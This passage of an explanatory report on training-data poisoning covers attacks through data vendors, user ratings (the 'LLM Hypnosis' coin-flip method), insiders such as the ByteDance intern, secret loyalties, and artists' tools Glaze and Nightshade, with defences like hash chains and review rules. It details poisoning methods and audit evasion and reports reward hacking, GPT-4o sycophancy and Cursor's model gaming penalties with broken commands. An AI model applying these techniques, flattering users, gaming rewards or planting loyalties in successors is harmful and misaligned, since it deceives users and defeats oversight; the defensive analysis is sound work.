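If 200 of 10,000 tasks are poisoned, a random sample of 100 tasks (1%) has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 are poisoned, the chance falls to 18%, and the buyer would have to read 10% of the set to raise it to 88%. Whoever reads the sample also has to recognise the poison, which would be easy with Guo's tasks but probably much harder with a wrong package name. The buyer must then treat one suspicious example as a reason to search the rest. The 90% rule in *Safe RLHF* is suited to catching careless work but would let a small amount of deliberate poison through.

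Contracts can require a vendor to name its subcontractors, keep the original submissions, allow inspections and report a break-in within days. A developer that learned of a break-in quickly could keep recent deliveries out of training. Such terms give a vendor more reason to be careful, but nobody can enforce them against an anonymous uploader. Developers generally don't publish these contracts, so outsiders can't tell how common such terms are.

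A vendor can also sign its deliveries by calculating a hash of each file and signing the hash with a secret key. The buyer checks both on arrival. Like Wikimedia's hashes, these signatures catch only changes made after they are created, and they fail if somebody has taken over the signing process. In June 2026, attackers with stolen publishing credentials released malicious versions of 32 software packages that carried integrity signatures, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. A vendor should therefore keep its signing key away from the systems that hold the data.

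For public datasets, a developer can review one version, record its hash and refuse later versions until someone has reviewed them too. Installing only specified versions also protected some LiteLLM users from malicious code, because they ran its official packaged version, which lists the exact version of each component to install. Checking versions this way helps against someone who takes over a trusted dataset, but not against poison that was already in the dataset when the developer first reviewed it.

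Provenance records list who wrote each example, when, and who changed it afterwards. After a break-in, a buyer could use them to find the altered examples and work out which models had trained on them. The buyer should keep its own copy of the records, since an intruder who can edit the vendor's data may also be able to edit its records. A dishonest vendor could also invent the records.

Finally, a developer can examine the model after training on the data. Ordinary tests usually miss backdoors, so Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to extract fragments of training data from a model and reconstructs possible triggers from them. The company tested it on 47 poisoned models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. The scanner might miss the attack in *Thought-Transfer*, where the only trigger was an ordinary request for a certain kind of program.

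Whether a backdoor works can also depend on the software around the model. The backdoor that Syros and colleagues put in their larger model responded to its trigger in 95% of trials in Anthropic's Claude Code but in none in Pi, another programming agent. In Pi, the model issued the harmful command in 2% of the trials without the trigger, so a developer who tested it only there could easily have missed the backdoor.

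## Users whose feedback is used for retraining

Unlike a data vendor, a chatbot's users can't write the answers it is trained on. They can only type prompts and rate the replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A user who wants the model to say that otters invented the tap can ask who invented it, but the model will almost never say it was otters, so the user will rarely get the chance to approve that answer. Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around this limit and used it to change what a small model treated as true.

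### Getting the model to write the false answer

The enthusiast puts two sentences in the prompt, one saying that otters invented the tap and the other that people did. They ask the model to flip a coin and reply with one of them. If the model picks the otter sentence, the enthusiast presses thumbs up. If it picks the other, they press thumbs down or move on. The developer then receives an answer its own model generated, with a rating from a real user.

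Hilel's team trained on such ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs. A thumbs up makes the model more likely to give that answer to the same prompt, and some of the change carries over to similar prompts. To help it carry over, the team also tried ending the coin-flip prompt with the ordinary question, such as who invented the tap.

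The method works best when the model is about equally likely to pick either sentence. Suppose it picks the false one with probability p. In a simplified calculation, one thumbs up shifts the model's preference by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because training has little to add to an answer that was already likely. But the false sentence only comes up in a share p of attempts. The average effect of each attempt is therefore proportional to

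p × (1 − p)

If the model gives the false sentence with probability p, the expected effect of a user approving it scales with p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.05 when p is 5% or 95%. Asking the question directly puts p near zero, so there is almost never a false answer to approve. Ordering the model to repeat the false sentence puts p near one, so approval changes the model very little. Also pressing thumbs down on the true sentence doubles the effect, which is still largest when p is 50%.

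### What the ratings changed

The researchers used Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. For the tests with invented facts, they trained it on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 (10%) came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset. They counted the attack as a success if the trained model assigned a higher probability to a planted statement than to an honest one.

To find an upper limit, the researchers first let the attacker write the answers as well as rate them. Success reached 97% and 93%, but ordinary users can't write the answers. The table shows the results for attackers who could only write prompts and rate replies.

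| Planted content | Success before poisoning | Success after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, coin flip only | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, coin flip and question | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | about 27–34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53–60% |

The invented animals included the "wag", which supposedly lives in the African jungle. The news consisted of four false headlines, including one about a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500. The insecure code connected to a cryptocurrency exchange without checking that the site was genuine, so someone could intercept the traffic.

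With two statements to choose from, 50% means the model has no overall preference. The coin flip alone therefore took Zephyr from nearly always preferring the honest statement about an animal to preferring neither. The starting rate was much higher for financial news because the small model already favoured a false headline about a third of the time.

The code attack also needed far more poisoned ratings. The experiment that reached 53% used 2,000 out of 5,000 (40%), although Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred ratings were enough.

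For the financial news, the team varied the number of poisoned ratings from 10 to 1,000 and trained 240 models for each combination of poisoned and clean data. Success rose with the number of poisoned ratings, reaching roughly 75% to 87% with 250 to 1,000 of them. With 1,000 poisoned ratings, increasing the clean ratings from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the poisoned share from 33% to 9% but lowered success only from 85% to 73%.

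This looks like more evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the clean data probably did little to counteract the poisoning. It came from a public dataset that Zephyr had already trained on, and its examples had nothing to do with the planted headlines. Real users would also ask about the Federal Reserve, and some would approve accurate answers, which could weaken the attack.

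### From preferring a statement to writing it

A user who asks what a wag is doesn't ask the model to choose between two statements, so the 2026 revision of *LLM Hypnosis* added open-ended questions. It used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers repeated the planted claim or showed subtler signs of it. The attack mostly failed this test. It was also weak when the researchers replaced the KTO training method with DPO.

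The headline percentages therefore overstate what other users would notice. The BenchDoor experiments found a similar gap between how a model ranks answers and what it writes. Changing a ranking could still matter in a product that asks a model to choose between options, but it achieves less than getting a chatbot to state a false claim unprompted.

Zephyr's score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, even in the privileged condition. The study covered one model, two invented animals, four headlines and one coding flaw. Hilel's team acknowledges that companies may already filter out such feedback.

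### Which products learn from their users

Users can easily supply data for such an attack. All six developers examined in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) trained on users' chats by default. Most, but not all, offered an opt-out. Some also let human reviewers read transcripts for training, according to Stanford University's summary of the study (2025).

Companies have since widened what they collect. In August 2025, Anthropic switched to training on users' chats unless they opt out, and it keeps data from those who don't opt out for five years instead of 30 days, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026). Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google said it would train on photos and other material uploaded through Search unless users opted out. These policies often don't cover business customers.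 OpenAI, for example, does not train by default on data sent through its programming interface, according to ConductAtlas, which reviews platforms' terms.

Bryme's *Three settings, three different meanings of “no”* quotes OpenAI's warning that if a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole conversation too, for up to five years, but first removes the link to the user's ID. Removing that link protects honest users but could make a poisoner's other ratings harder to find later.

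A company's permission to train on a conversation doesn't show how much a user's rating counts. Meta has published an unusually detailed account of one system that learned from the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the reward model's scores, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

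Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, so the team oversampled these replies until they made up 10% of a million training examples. This would help a poisoner, because 200 hearts are as many as ordinary users give over about 200,000 replies, and oversampling would give each reply with a heart about 110 times the weight of a reply without one. But those 200 hearts would still be only 0.2% of the roughly 100,000 in the dataset.

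Han and colleagues tried removing examples that rewarded unsafe answers, but this helped only slightly, so they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety score to counteract them. A safety score isn't designed to penalise a harmless-looking falsehood about taps, though the helpfulness score might do so if it detected the error.

The reward model is probably a better obstacle, because the assistant has to write the planted claim during training before the reward model can reinforce it, as with Rando and Tramèr's dishonest raters. Meta drew prompts for this stage from real use, so a coin-flip prompt could conceivably reappear there, but nobody seems to have tested Hilel's attack on such a system.

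In live tests, the version with the strongest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version without that signal. During some of its training, it had also learned to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". No attacker was involved. The model had learned an easy way to get high scores from the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking.

### Retraining every few hours

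Some products retrain their models on user behavior, without needing explicit ratings. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor does this with its coding model. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, updates the model, tests it and releases it, as often as every five hours. It tracks, among other results, whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends an unhappy follow-up.

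A poisoner could pose as a satisfied user by keeping insecure code and moving on. Each person's influence should be small, because the method needs very large batches to make progress. Testing before release is meant to catch significant drops in performance, so it might well miss a flaw that appeared only in one kind of program. Jackson and colleagues mention no limit on how much one account can contribute.

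Filters can also have unintended effects. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued a broken command. The model then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user feedback changing a commercial chatbot involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the older version the next day.

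OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. This signal probably amplified the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

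The episode shows that OpenAI gave ratings enough weight to help change the model's manner for everyone, but not that one person could do the same. Millions of honest users pushed in roughly the same direction, whereas a poisoner would have to outweigh them or choose a subject they had no opinion on. OpenAI also never published how much of the change came from the ratings alone.

The checks before release are just as relevant to poisoning. OpenAI tried the new version on a small group of users and measured, among other things, how often they gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. The results were good, as expected from a model trained to earn thumbs up. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and has since said it would add one.

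Flattery was easy to notice once the model was public because it affected all kinds of conversation. But a false answer about the tap would appear only when someone asked about taps, and most people who saw it would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is often cited as an early example of users poisoning a model. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016, designed to write like a young American. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, many racist or otherwise offensive, and Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

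Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets by telling it to "repeat after me", so those tweets don't show that its training data had been poisoned. In the standard account, Tay used its conversations as training data, and hostile users skewed that data by repeatedly feeding it offensive language. PromptRiskDB reproduces this account from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Tay also wrote strange things without such a command. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Abuse from other users may have altered the model, but a crude text generator might also have produced the sentence from its original data.

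Better evidence of retraining would be a phrase that users taught Tay and that it later used, unprompted, with somebody else. In a statement also in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, which fits either explanation. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built in the repeat command or Tay learned it. The incident shows that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot within hours, but it is weak evidence that they retrained it.

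### Spammers who vote on their own mail

Spam filters provide much firmer evidence that attackers deliberately misuse feedback buttons. Email services let users mark messages as spam or not spam, and use these reports to improve their filters. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, adds that the company regularly saw the most advanced groups do this.

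In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which kept their servers off blocklists for longer. The researchers' software grouped suspicious accounts and flagged 1.1 million as potentially compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

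Spammers have a stronger motive than most people who might poison a chatbot, because each message that gets through can earn money and they can quickly see whether the attack is working. An advertiser or fraudster might have a similar motive to change a chatbot's recommendations, but there seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone changing a commercial language model this way.

In one respect, a chatbot is easier to mislead than a spam filter. Thousands of people may receive the same spam message, so honest votes can outweigh false ones. But only one user sees a given chatbot conversation, so other users can't outvote a false rating the way a paid rater's colleagues sometimes can.

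### Limiting what one account can do

Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report less weight. Suppose a user's first rating counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. Two hundred ratings from one account would then count about as much as six full ratings. But 200 accounts that each gave one rating would keep full weight, so the defence depends on how hard it is to get accounts.

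In 2012, phone-verified accounts cost $120 to $150 per thousand, according to RIPE's *Abuse at Scale*, the slides of a talk by Google's abuse team. At that price, and with a limit of five ratings per account, 250 poisoned ratings would need 50 accounts and cost less than $8. If the poisoner instead needed 10% of a million ratings, they would need 20,000 accounts, at a cost of up to $3,000. Google's team considered these prices high enough to make bulk spam unprofitable, but a poisoner might need far fewer accounts than a spammer. (The prices are old, and an account with a chatbot company may cost more or less.)

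Stricter identity checks raise the price of fake accounts but can push attackers towards real ones. The same slides describe how spammers switched from mass sign-ups to hijacking around 2010, logging in to more than 100,000 accounts a day with stolen passwords. Because a hijacked account has a genuine owner and years of normal activity, a developer has to detect it by looking for unusual behaviour, such as many accounts approving the same odd claim.

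A developer could also look at the conversations themselves. The coin-flip prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* are conspicuous because they contain the entire answer. A filter could ignore ratings of answers that the model mostly copied from the user's prompt. It would also discard some honest feedback, such as ratings from people who asked the model to correct their spelling, and subtler prompts might still get through.

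### Waiting before training

A delay between collecting feedback and training on it gives the developer time to find bad accounts and remove their ratings. It also gives attackers fewer chances to check a new version, see which ratings worked and adjust the next batch. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas a model that changes every five hours could go through more than 30 versions in a week.

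According to earlier work, attackers who adapt in this way can do considerably more damage than those who must choose all their poisoned data in advance. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) builds on that work by deriving guaranteed limits on the damage an adaptive attacker can do. These limits cover only simple tasks, such as estimating an average or sorting data into two classes, and no comparable guarantee exists for a chatbot.

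Bursztein suggests running a new version of a spam filter alongside the old one on the same traffic and comparing their decisions, then checking that the new version correctly classifies a trusted set of examples. A chatbot's developer could run similar tests with questions and answers. The trusted set would catch the enthusiast's claim only if it included a question about who invented the tap. Comparing the two versions' answers could catch it even if nobody had anticipated the subject, provided that users asked about taps during the trial and someone investigated why the answers had changed.

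## Insiders at the developer

Employees can access the computers where training runs, while users can influence training only through the ratings a developer chooses to use. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of its models. The company accused him of tampering with code and training jobs, not of poisoning data, but the case shows in unusual detail what a junior insider can access.

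### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance confirmed the intern's dismissal in October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. It said the intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training in its commercial technology team, according to Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). The company called claims about 8,000 GPUs (the chips that train models) and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". It also said online operations and other commercial projects were unaffected, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

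In an internal notice that November, ByteDance said the intern had been unhappy with how his team allocated resources and had written and altered code to attack the company's training jobs in June and July. The intern, Tian Keyu, repeatedly denied this. ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode reported.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), but Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the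 company's legal costs.

By then Tian had admitted part of the interference. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he said that another intern had been taking computing resources from quieter colleagues and stopping their programs. He had GPT write a program that stalled or stopped the other intern's jobs, and used it about five times in ten days. He rejects the word "poisoning" for what he did.

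Former colleagues, some under their own names, responded with a much more serious account. They allege that the tampering ran from March 2024 to the end of July and affected the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. Tian had not publicly answered these allegations by mid-October.

### Tampering with code and tampering with data

Tampering with the training procedure is closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning. The programs Tian admits to using stopped training jobs, which is not typical of model poisoning, since an attacker who poisons a model wants it to finish training and then misbehave.

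One allegation by his colleagues comes closer to data poisoning. LlamaGen learned to draw pictures from captions, which an existing language model first converted into numbers. The colleagues say that Tian added noise to this language model's parameters, according to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. If so, LlamaGen trained on corrupted versions of its captions, although the captions themselves were unchanged.

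The team kept the language model in a shared directory. According to the colleagues' account, as summarised by 凤凰网, training recovered once the project's author downloaded a fresh copy. Comparing the shared copy's hash with the original's would have exposed the change immediately.

Goku's problems took longer to explain. The colleagues describe debugging from May to July, rarely able to tell whether a failure came from hardware, data, settings or code. On 30 July, someone noticed by chance that the data-loading code on one machine had been altered. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day the team found suspicious code in Tian's own directory.

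Colleagues would probably have less reason to look for a data poisoner. The Goku team searched because training kept failing, but a model with a backdoor can look normal in routine tests.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. There appears to be no publicly known case of an insider planting training data to change a commercial model's behaviour, though some AI company employees are said to support efforts to feed crawlers corrupted text from outside the companies.

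### What an insider can reach

If the otter enthusiast takes a job at an AI developer and has permission to add files to the filtered corpus, they no longer need to worry about whether crawlers will find their text or how likely it is to be included.

This makes much larger attacks practical. The most successful backdoor in the agentic study used about 500,000 short documents, or 100 million tokens. If an average of one in twenty of a web publisher's pages survived the filters, Common Crawl would have to fetch 10 million pages for that many to reach the training data. An insider could add the same text as a single file of about 400 megabytes, at roughly four bytes per token.

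It also matters less to an insider whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. If the agentic backdoor needed 0.1% of the tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the file would grow to about 24 gigabytes, which still fits on a memory stick. Colleagues would be more likely to notice a file that large, but the enthusiast could still produce it, which no commenter could do.

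An insider may also be able to choose which stage of training to poison. Later training on clean data can remove a backdoor, so a poisoner would generally prefer a late stage. But developers keep updating models after release, and an employee can't be sure which round of training will be the last.

An insider may also be able to run drafts through the company's filters and revise the ones that fail, while an outsider has to guess how the company selects its data. Revision didn't help the planted comments in Graf's study, but an insider who writes whole documents controls everything the filter scores.

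Some insiders can edit the records that would identify them. Tian's colleagues allege that his scripts restored the original modification times of files he had replaced. ByteDance's team relied on login records to connect him to the altered machine. Someone with control over those records could have deleted them or changed them to implicate somebody else.

Few employees have all of these advantages. At a large developer, the person who runs the web filters may have no access to post-training data or to the security team's logs. An employee is also known to the developer and has a job to lose, although being caught doesn't always end a career. Tian's new AI company, for example, has raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million.

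### Secret loyalties

An employee with this much access could try to make a model secretly loyal to someone, which goes beyond training it to give a fixed response to a trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes models that advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, might be a hostile government or an executive at the AI company.

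A model that was secretly loyal to the enthusiast might recommend the enthusiast's plumbing firm to a housing association, play down a rival's good reviews, and behave properly when its input looked like a test. The enthusiast would not have to foresee any of these situations, because the model would infer what helped in each one.

Researchers have trained small demonstrations of secret loyalty. The position paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That case shows that a commercial model can give one person's views special weight, but not that anyone planted the behaviour, let alone through poisoned data.

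The larger danger, still a forecast, is that a loyal model might help someone seize power. Forethought, a research organisation, describes how in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which it labels a rough note with conclusions it is less confident in than usual. It expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. If a company then left nearly all its research to AI, a loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors so that they shared its loyalty. Eventually every advanced system at the company might serve the same principal.

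Forethought considers three versions of the attack.

- The model pursues the hidden goal all the time, without needing a trigger.

- The model pursues the goal only after reading a password. An insider could put the password in a system prompt or in the company's code, and each copy of the model that read it could pass it on to others.

- The password only removes the model's safety limits, so that it follows any instruction. An insider could then use the model to help plant a loyalty in a later one.

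Forethought finds the last version much less worrying, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against.

Nobody knows how much poisoned data a general loyalty would take. The model would have to pursue a goal in situations that its training examples never covered, which suggests that a loyalty would take more examples than a fixed backdoor. But a large model has already learned who a famous politician is, what that politician wants and how a biased adviser behaves, so the poison might only need to connect these.

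### Do defenders have the advantage?

Dave Banerjee, who writes about protecting AI systems from tampering, argued in May 2026 that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals in training without anyone intending it. His main reason is that a secret loyalty always has a person or group behind it.

Defenders can list the principals a model might secretly serve. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority ones, such as senior officials in powerful states and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with suitable access. An auditor can then test whether the model favours each of them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a similar point. In January 2026, Forethought guessed that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty just by questioning the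 model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), however, detection stayed low overall, though it improved when auditors knew the principal.

Catching an insider also helps prevent further attacks. A company can dismiss an employee who planted a hidden loyalty in a model and then retrain the model, whereas the process that produced an accidental flaw may produce another. Dismissing the employee is less effective against a government, which can recruit somebody else.

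Banerjee also expects loyalties to differ between companies, since few people could infiltrate all of them. If one company's model were secretly loyal to the enthusiast, models from two other companies could check its advice about plumbers and might detect the bias. But this check only works if several companies have comparable models, and Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead.

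His most practical suggestion is to monitor what employees ask AI systems to do. He expects the attacker to need an AI researcher's help to plant a loyalty, and to have to ask for it in fairly plain language. Tian's account partly supports this idea, since he had GPT write his program. But a request for code that stops a running job looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows whose job it is. The enthusiast could also divide the work into innocent-looking requests, or use a model outside the company.

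Banerjee also suggests, only as a possibility, that defenders could copy an attacker's method, plant loyalties in test models and learn what traces they leave. His arguments make a fair case that there is more defenders can use against a secret loyalty than against accidental misalignment. The arguments don't show that developers are doing this work, and he doubts that they are.

### Hackers and AI systems on the inside

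Forethought worries about employees, foreign powers with advanced hacking capabilities, misaligned AI systems, and combinations of these. A hacker who logs in with an engineer's stolen credentials can reach whatever that engineer can, just as stolen access to a data vendor could expose what the vendor holds. The hacker knows less than an employee about how the company works but also risks less, because nobody in the office will come under suspicion except perhaps the engineer.

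An AI system could become an insider if a developer gives it the work of a human insider. Developers such as OpenAI already have older models write training data for newer ones. If an older model had a hidden goal and could plan ahead, it might write examples that passed the goal on. Models would have more such opportunities as they do more of the work of choosing data and writing training code. They could also work much faster than a human saboteur and produce much more for others to check.

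There is no public evidence that a model has deliberately poisoned its successor's training data. In Clarke's experiment with lists of numbers, the first model passed on a behaviour that researchers had given it.

### Three levels of protection

Forethought compares three levels of security, which it calls Plans A, B and C.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the trained model for hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
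| Stop anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, or changing its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep tamper-proof records of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Forethought suspects that frontier companies are currently at Plan C. At that level, an insider probably wouldn't bother with data poisoning, because it would be easier to fine-tune a disloyal copy of the model and swap it for the audited one.

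Plan B closes that route, so the insider has to corrupt the model before the audit. The auditors then have to find a hidden behaviour without knowing what data the model was trained on. Forethought expects this to be inadequate in the long run and sees Plan B as a temporary measure while companies build the records for Plan A. It still suggests giving about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Research on Plan B is urgent because companies are most likely to be stuck with it if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

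With Plan A, a developer can filter the recorded data before training and search it again if the finished model behaves oddly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned examples, which supports checking the data.

### How a tamper-proof record could work

Forethought doesn't specify a design, but one standard method is a hash chain. Each time someone adds data, the software makes an entry that identifies the data, the person and the time. It then calculates

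hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on all the earlier entries. If the enthusiast altered entry 40 in a chain of 1,000, the hashes from the 40th to the 1,000th would no longer match.

An insider who controlled the whole record could recalculate all of these hashes. The developer should therefore regularly send the latest hash to somebody the training team can't overrule, such as an outside auditor. The training software must also refuse any data that isn't in the record, or an insider could add poisoned data without recording it.

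The developer has to keep the data as well as the hashes, because nobody can search a hash for a particular topic. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes and the developer needs them for training anyway. Recording everything generated during training is harder, including model-written answers, scores from reward models and the results of graded tasks. Users' conversations are also difficult to keep, because the developer may later have to delete them.

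A complete record shows what a model trained on, but someone still has to recognise the poisoned data. For example, a search for German would have found nothing in Clarke's lists. Forethought says an attacker with access to a half-trained model might be able to design harmless-looking data that pushes it towards a particular loyalty. It suggests that the company trace and vet the source of any data generated midway through training before using it.

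Tian admits to interfering with running programs, which data records would not have prevented. Nor would they have revealed most of what his former colleagues allege. A developer needs similar protection for its code, its software libraries and any existing models that help prepare the data.

### Requiring a second person's approval

A record of changes to the training data and code helps a developer identify a saboteur afterwards. To prevent sabotage, the developer can also require a second person to approve every change. A saboteur would then have to fool or recruit a colleague.

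How well a review requirement protects against insiders depends on who chooses the reviewer. Suppose 200 people may approve changes and two of them are conspirators. If software picks the reviewer at random, one conspirator's change has a 1 in 199 chance of going to the other, or about 0.5%. If the conspirators can choose their own reviewer, the requirement doesn't stop them. Even an honest reviewer can't read a million training examples, so the reviewer would check where the data came from, run automatic searches and read a sample.

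Approval also has to be technically impossible to bypass. The former ByteDance colleagues allege that Tian replaced software files directly on the machines. A reviewer who saw only submitted changes would have missed those replacements, so the machines themselves would have to reject unapproved files.

The rule should work fairly well against a hacker, who would need to take over two accounts instead of one. It is weaker against a senior executive, whose subordinates may approve a change because the boss asked for it. Banerjee considers company leaders and states the most worrying potential attackers because they may be able to bypass security and monitoring. A reviewer who reports to someone outside the training team would be harder to pressure.

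Approval by AI systems needs similar care. If one copy of a model writes a dataset and another approves it, both may have the same hidden goal. A person or a different company's model would be a more independent reviewer, though the developer might be reluctant to show its training data to a competitor's model.

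## Artists who alter their own images

Artists can poison training data openly, by altering their own pictures before they post them. Owners use this protective poisoning to deter developers from training on their work or to spoil the result. Two free programs from the University of Chicago, Glaze and Nightshade, make changes that people barely notice but that alter what an image generator learns. Legal and ethical questions aside, an artist has little to lose by being found out.

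### Two tools with different aims

Suppose the otter enthusiast sells watercolours and shows them on a website. A forger could download about 20 of the images and fine-tune a public image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, to produce pictures of anything in the enthusiast's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that this took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Their tool, also called Glaze, alters the images so that a model fine-tuned on them learns a different style, such as Van Gogh's.

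Nightshade targets developers who collect pictures from the whole web to train a base model. It corrupts what the model learns about a concept, such as "dog" or "fantasy art", which affects everyone who uses the model. Nightshade has to work when nearly all of the developer's pictures are clean, whereas Glaze works best when most of a forger's training pictures are altered.

Glaze grew out of meetings between the Chicago researchers and artists. One of the artists, the painter Karla Ortiz, told the researchers she would love a tool that made image generators produce bananas when someone put her name in a prompt, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*. Nightshade's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, not to break models, MediaNama (2024) reports. Ben Zhao, one of the researchers, told a University of Chicago podcast that the tool was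 meant to give copyright "a little bit of teeth".

Both tools build on research into unlearnable examples, which are data altered so that models can't learn properly from them. The same laboratory earlier released Fawkes, which alters photos of faces to mislead facial recognition.

### How a picture of a dog can train like a cat

Before an image generator learns from a picture, software called a feature extractor turns the picture into a list of numbers, its features. The generator then learns which features go with which captions. Two pictures can look almost the same to a person but have very different features.

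To poison the concept "dog", Nightshade starts with a photograph of a dog, x, and a picture of a cat, a, that an image generator has drawn. It then searches for a change to the photograph, δ, that makes

D(F(x + δ), F(a)) as small as possible, while size(δ) < p

Here F is the feature extractor, D is the distance between two sets of features, and p is the limit on how different the altered photograph may look to a person.

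If a picture's features were only two numbers, a dog might be at (9, 1) and a cat at (1, 9), about 11.3 apart. Tiny changes to many pixels could move the dog's features to (3, 7), which is 2.8 from the cat's. A visitor to the website would still see a dog with the caption "dog", but a generator trained on the picture would associate the word "dog" with features close to a cat's. After training on enough such pictures, it would draw cats when users asked for dogs. Altering one picture takes about a minute and a half on a good graphics card (Shan, Ding and colleagues, *Nightshade*, 2023).

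Glaze uses the same kind of search, but the image *a* is the artist's own picture redrawn in another style. The original and the redrawn version show the same subject, so most of the permitted change goes into style. Fawkes worked badly on paintings because it spread its changes over everything in the picture, including the objects and their positions.

Someone could also poison "dog" more crudely, by captioning ordinary pictures of cats as dogs. Developers often check whether captions match their pictures, however, and in the Nightshade experiments such a check caught 89% of the mislabelled pictures. It caught only 47% of Nightshade's. (In both cases, it also rejected 10% of clean pictures.)

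### What Nightshade did to four models

Shan and colleagues trained one image generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing ones, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 pictures each. They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). They counted an attack as successful when an automatic classifier labeled a generated picture as something other than the concept in the prompt. This happened with less than 8% of pictures from clean models.

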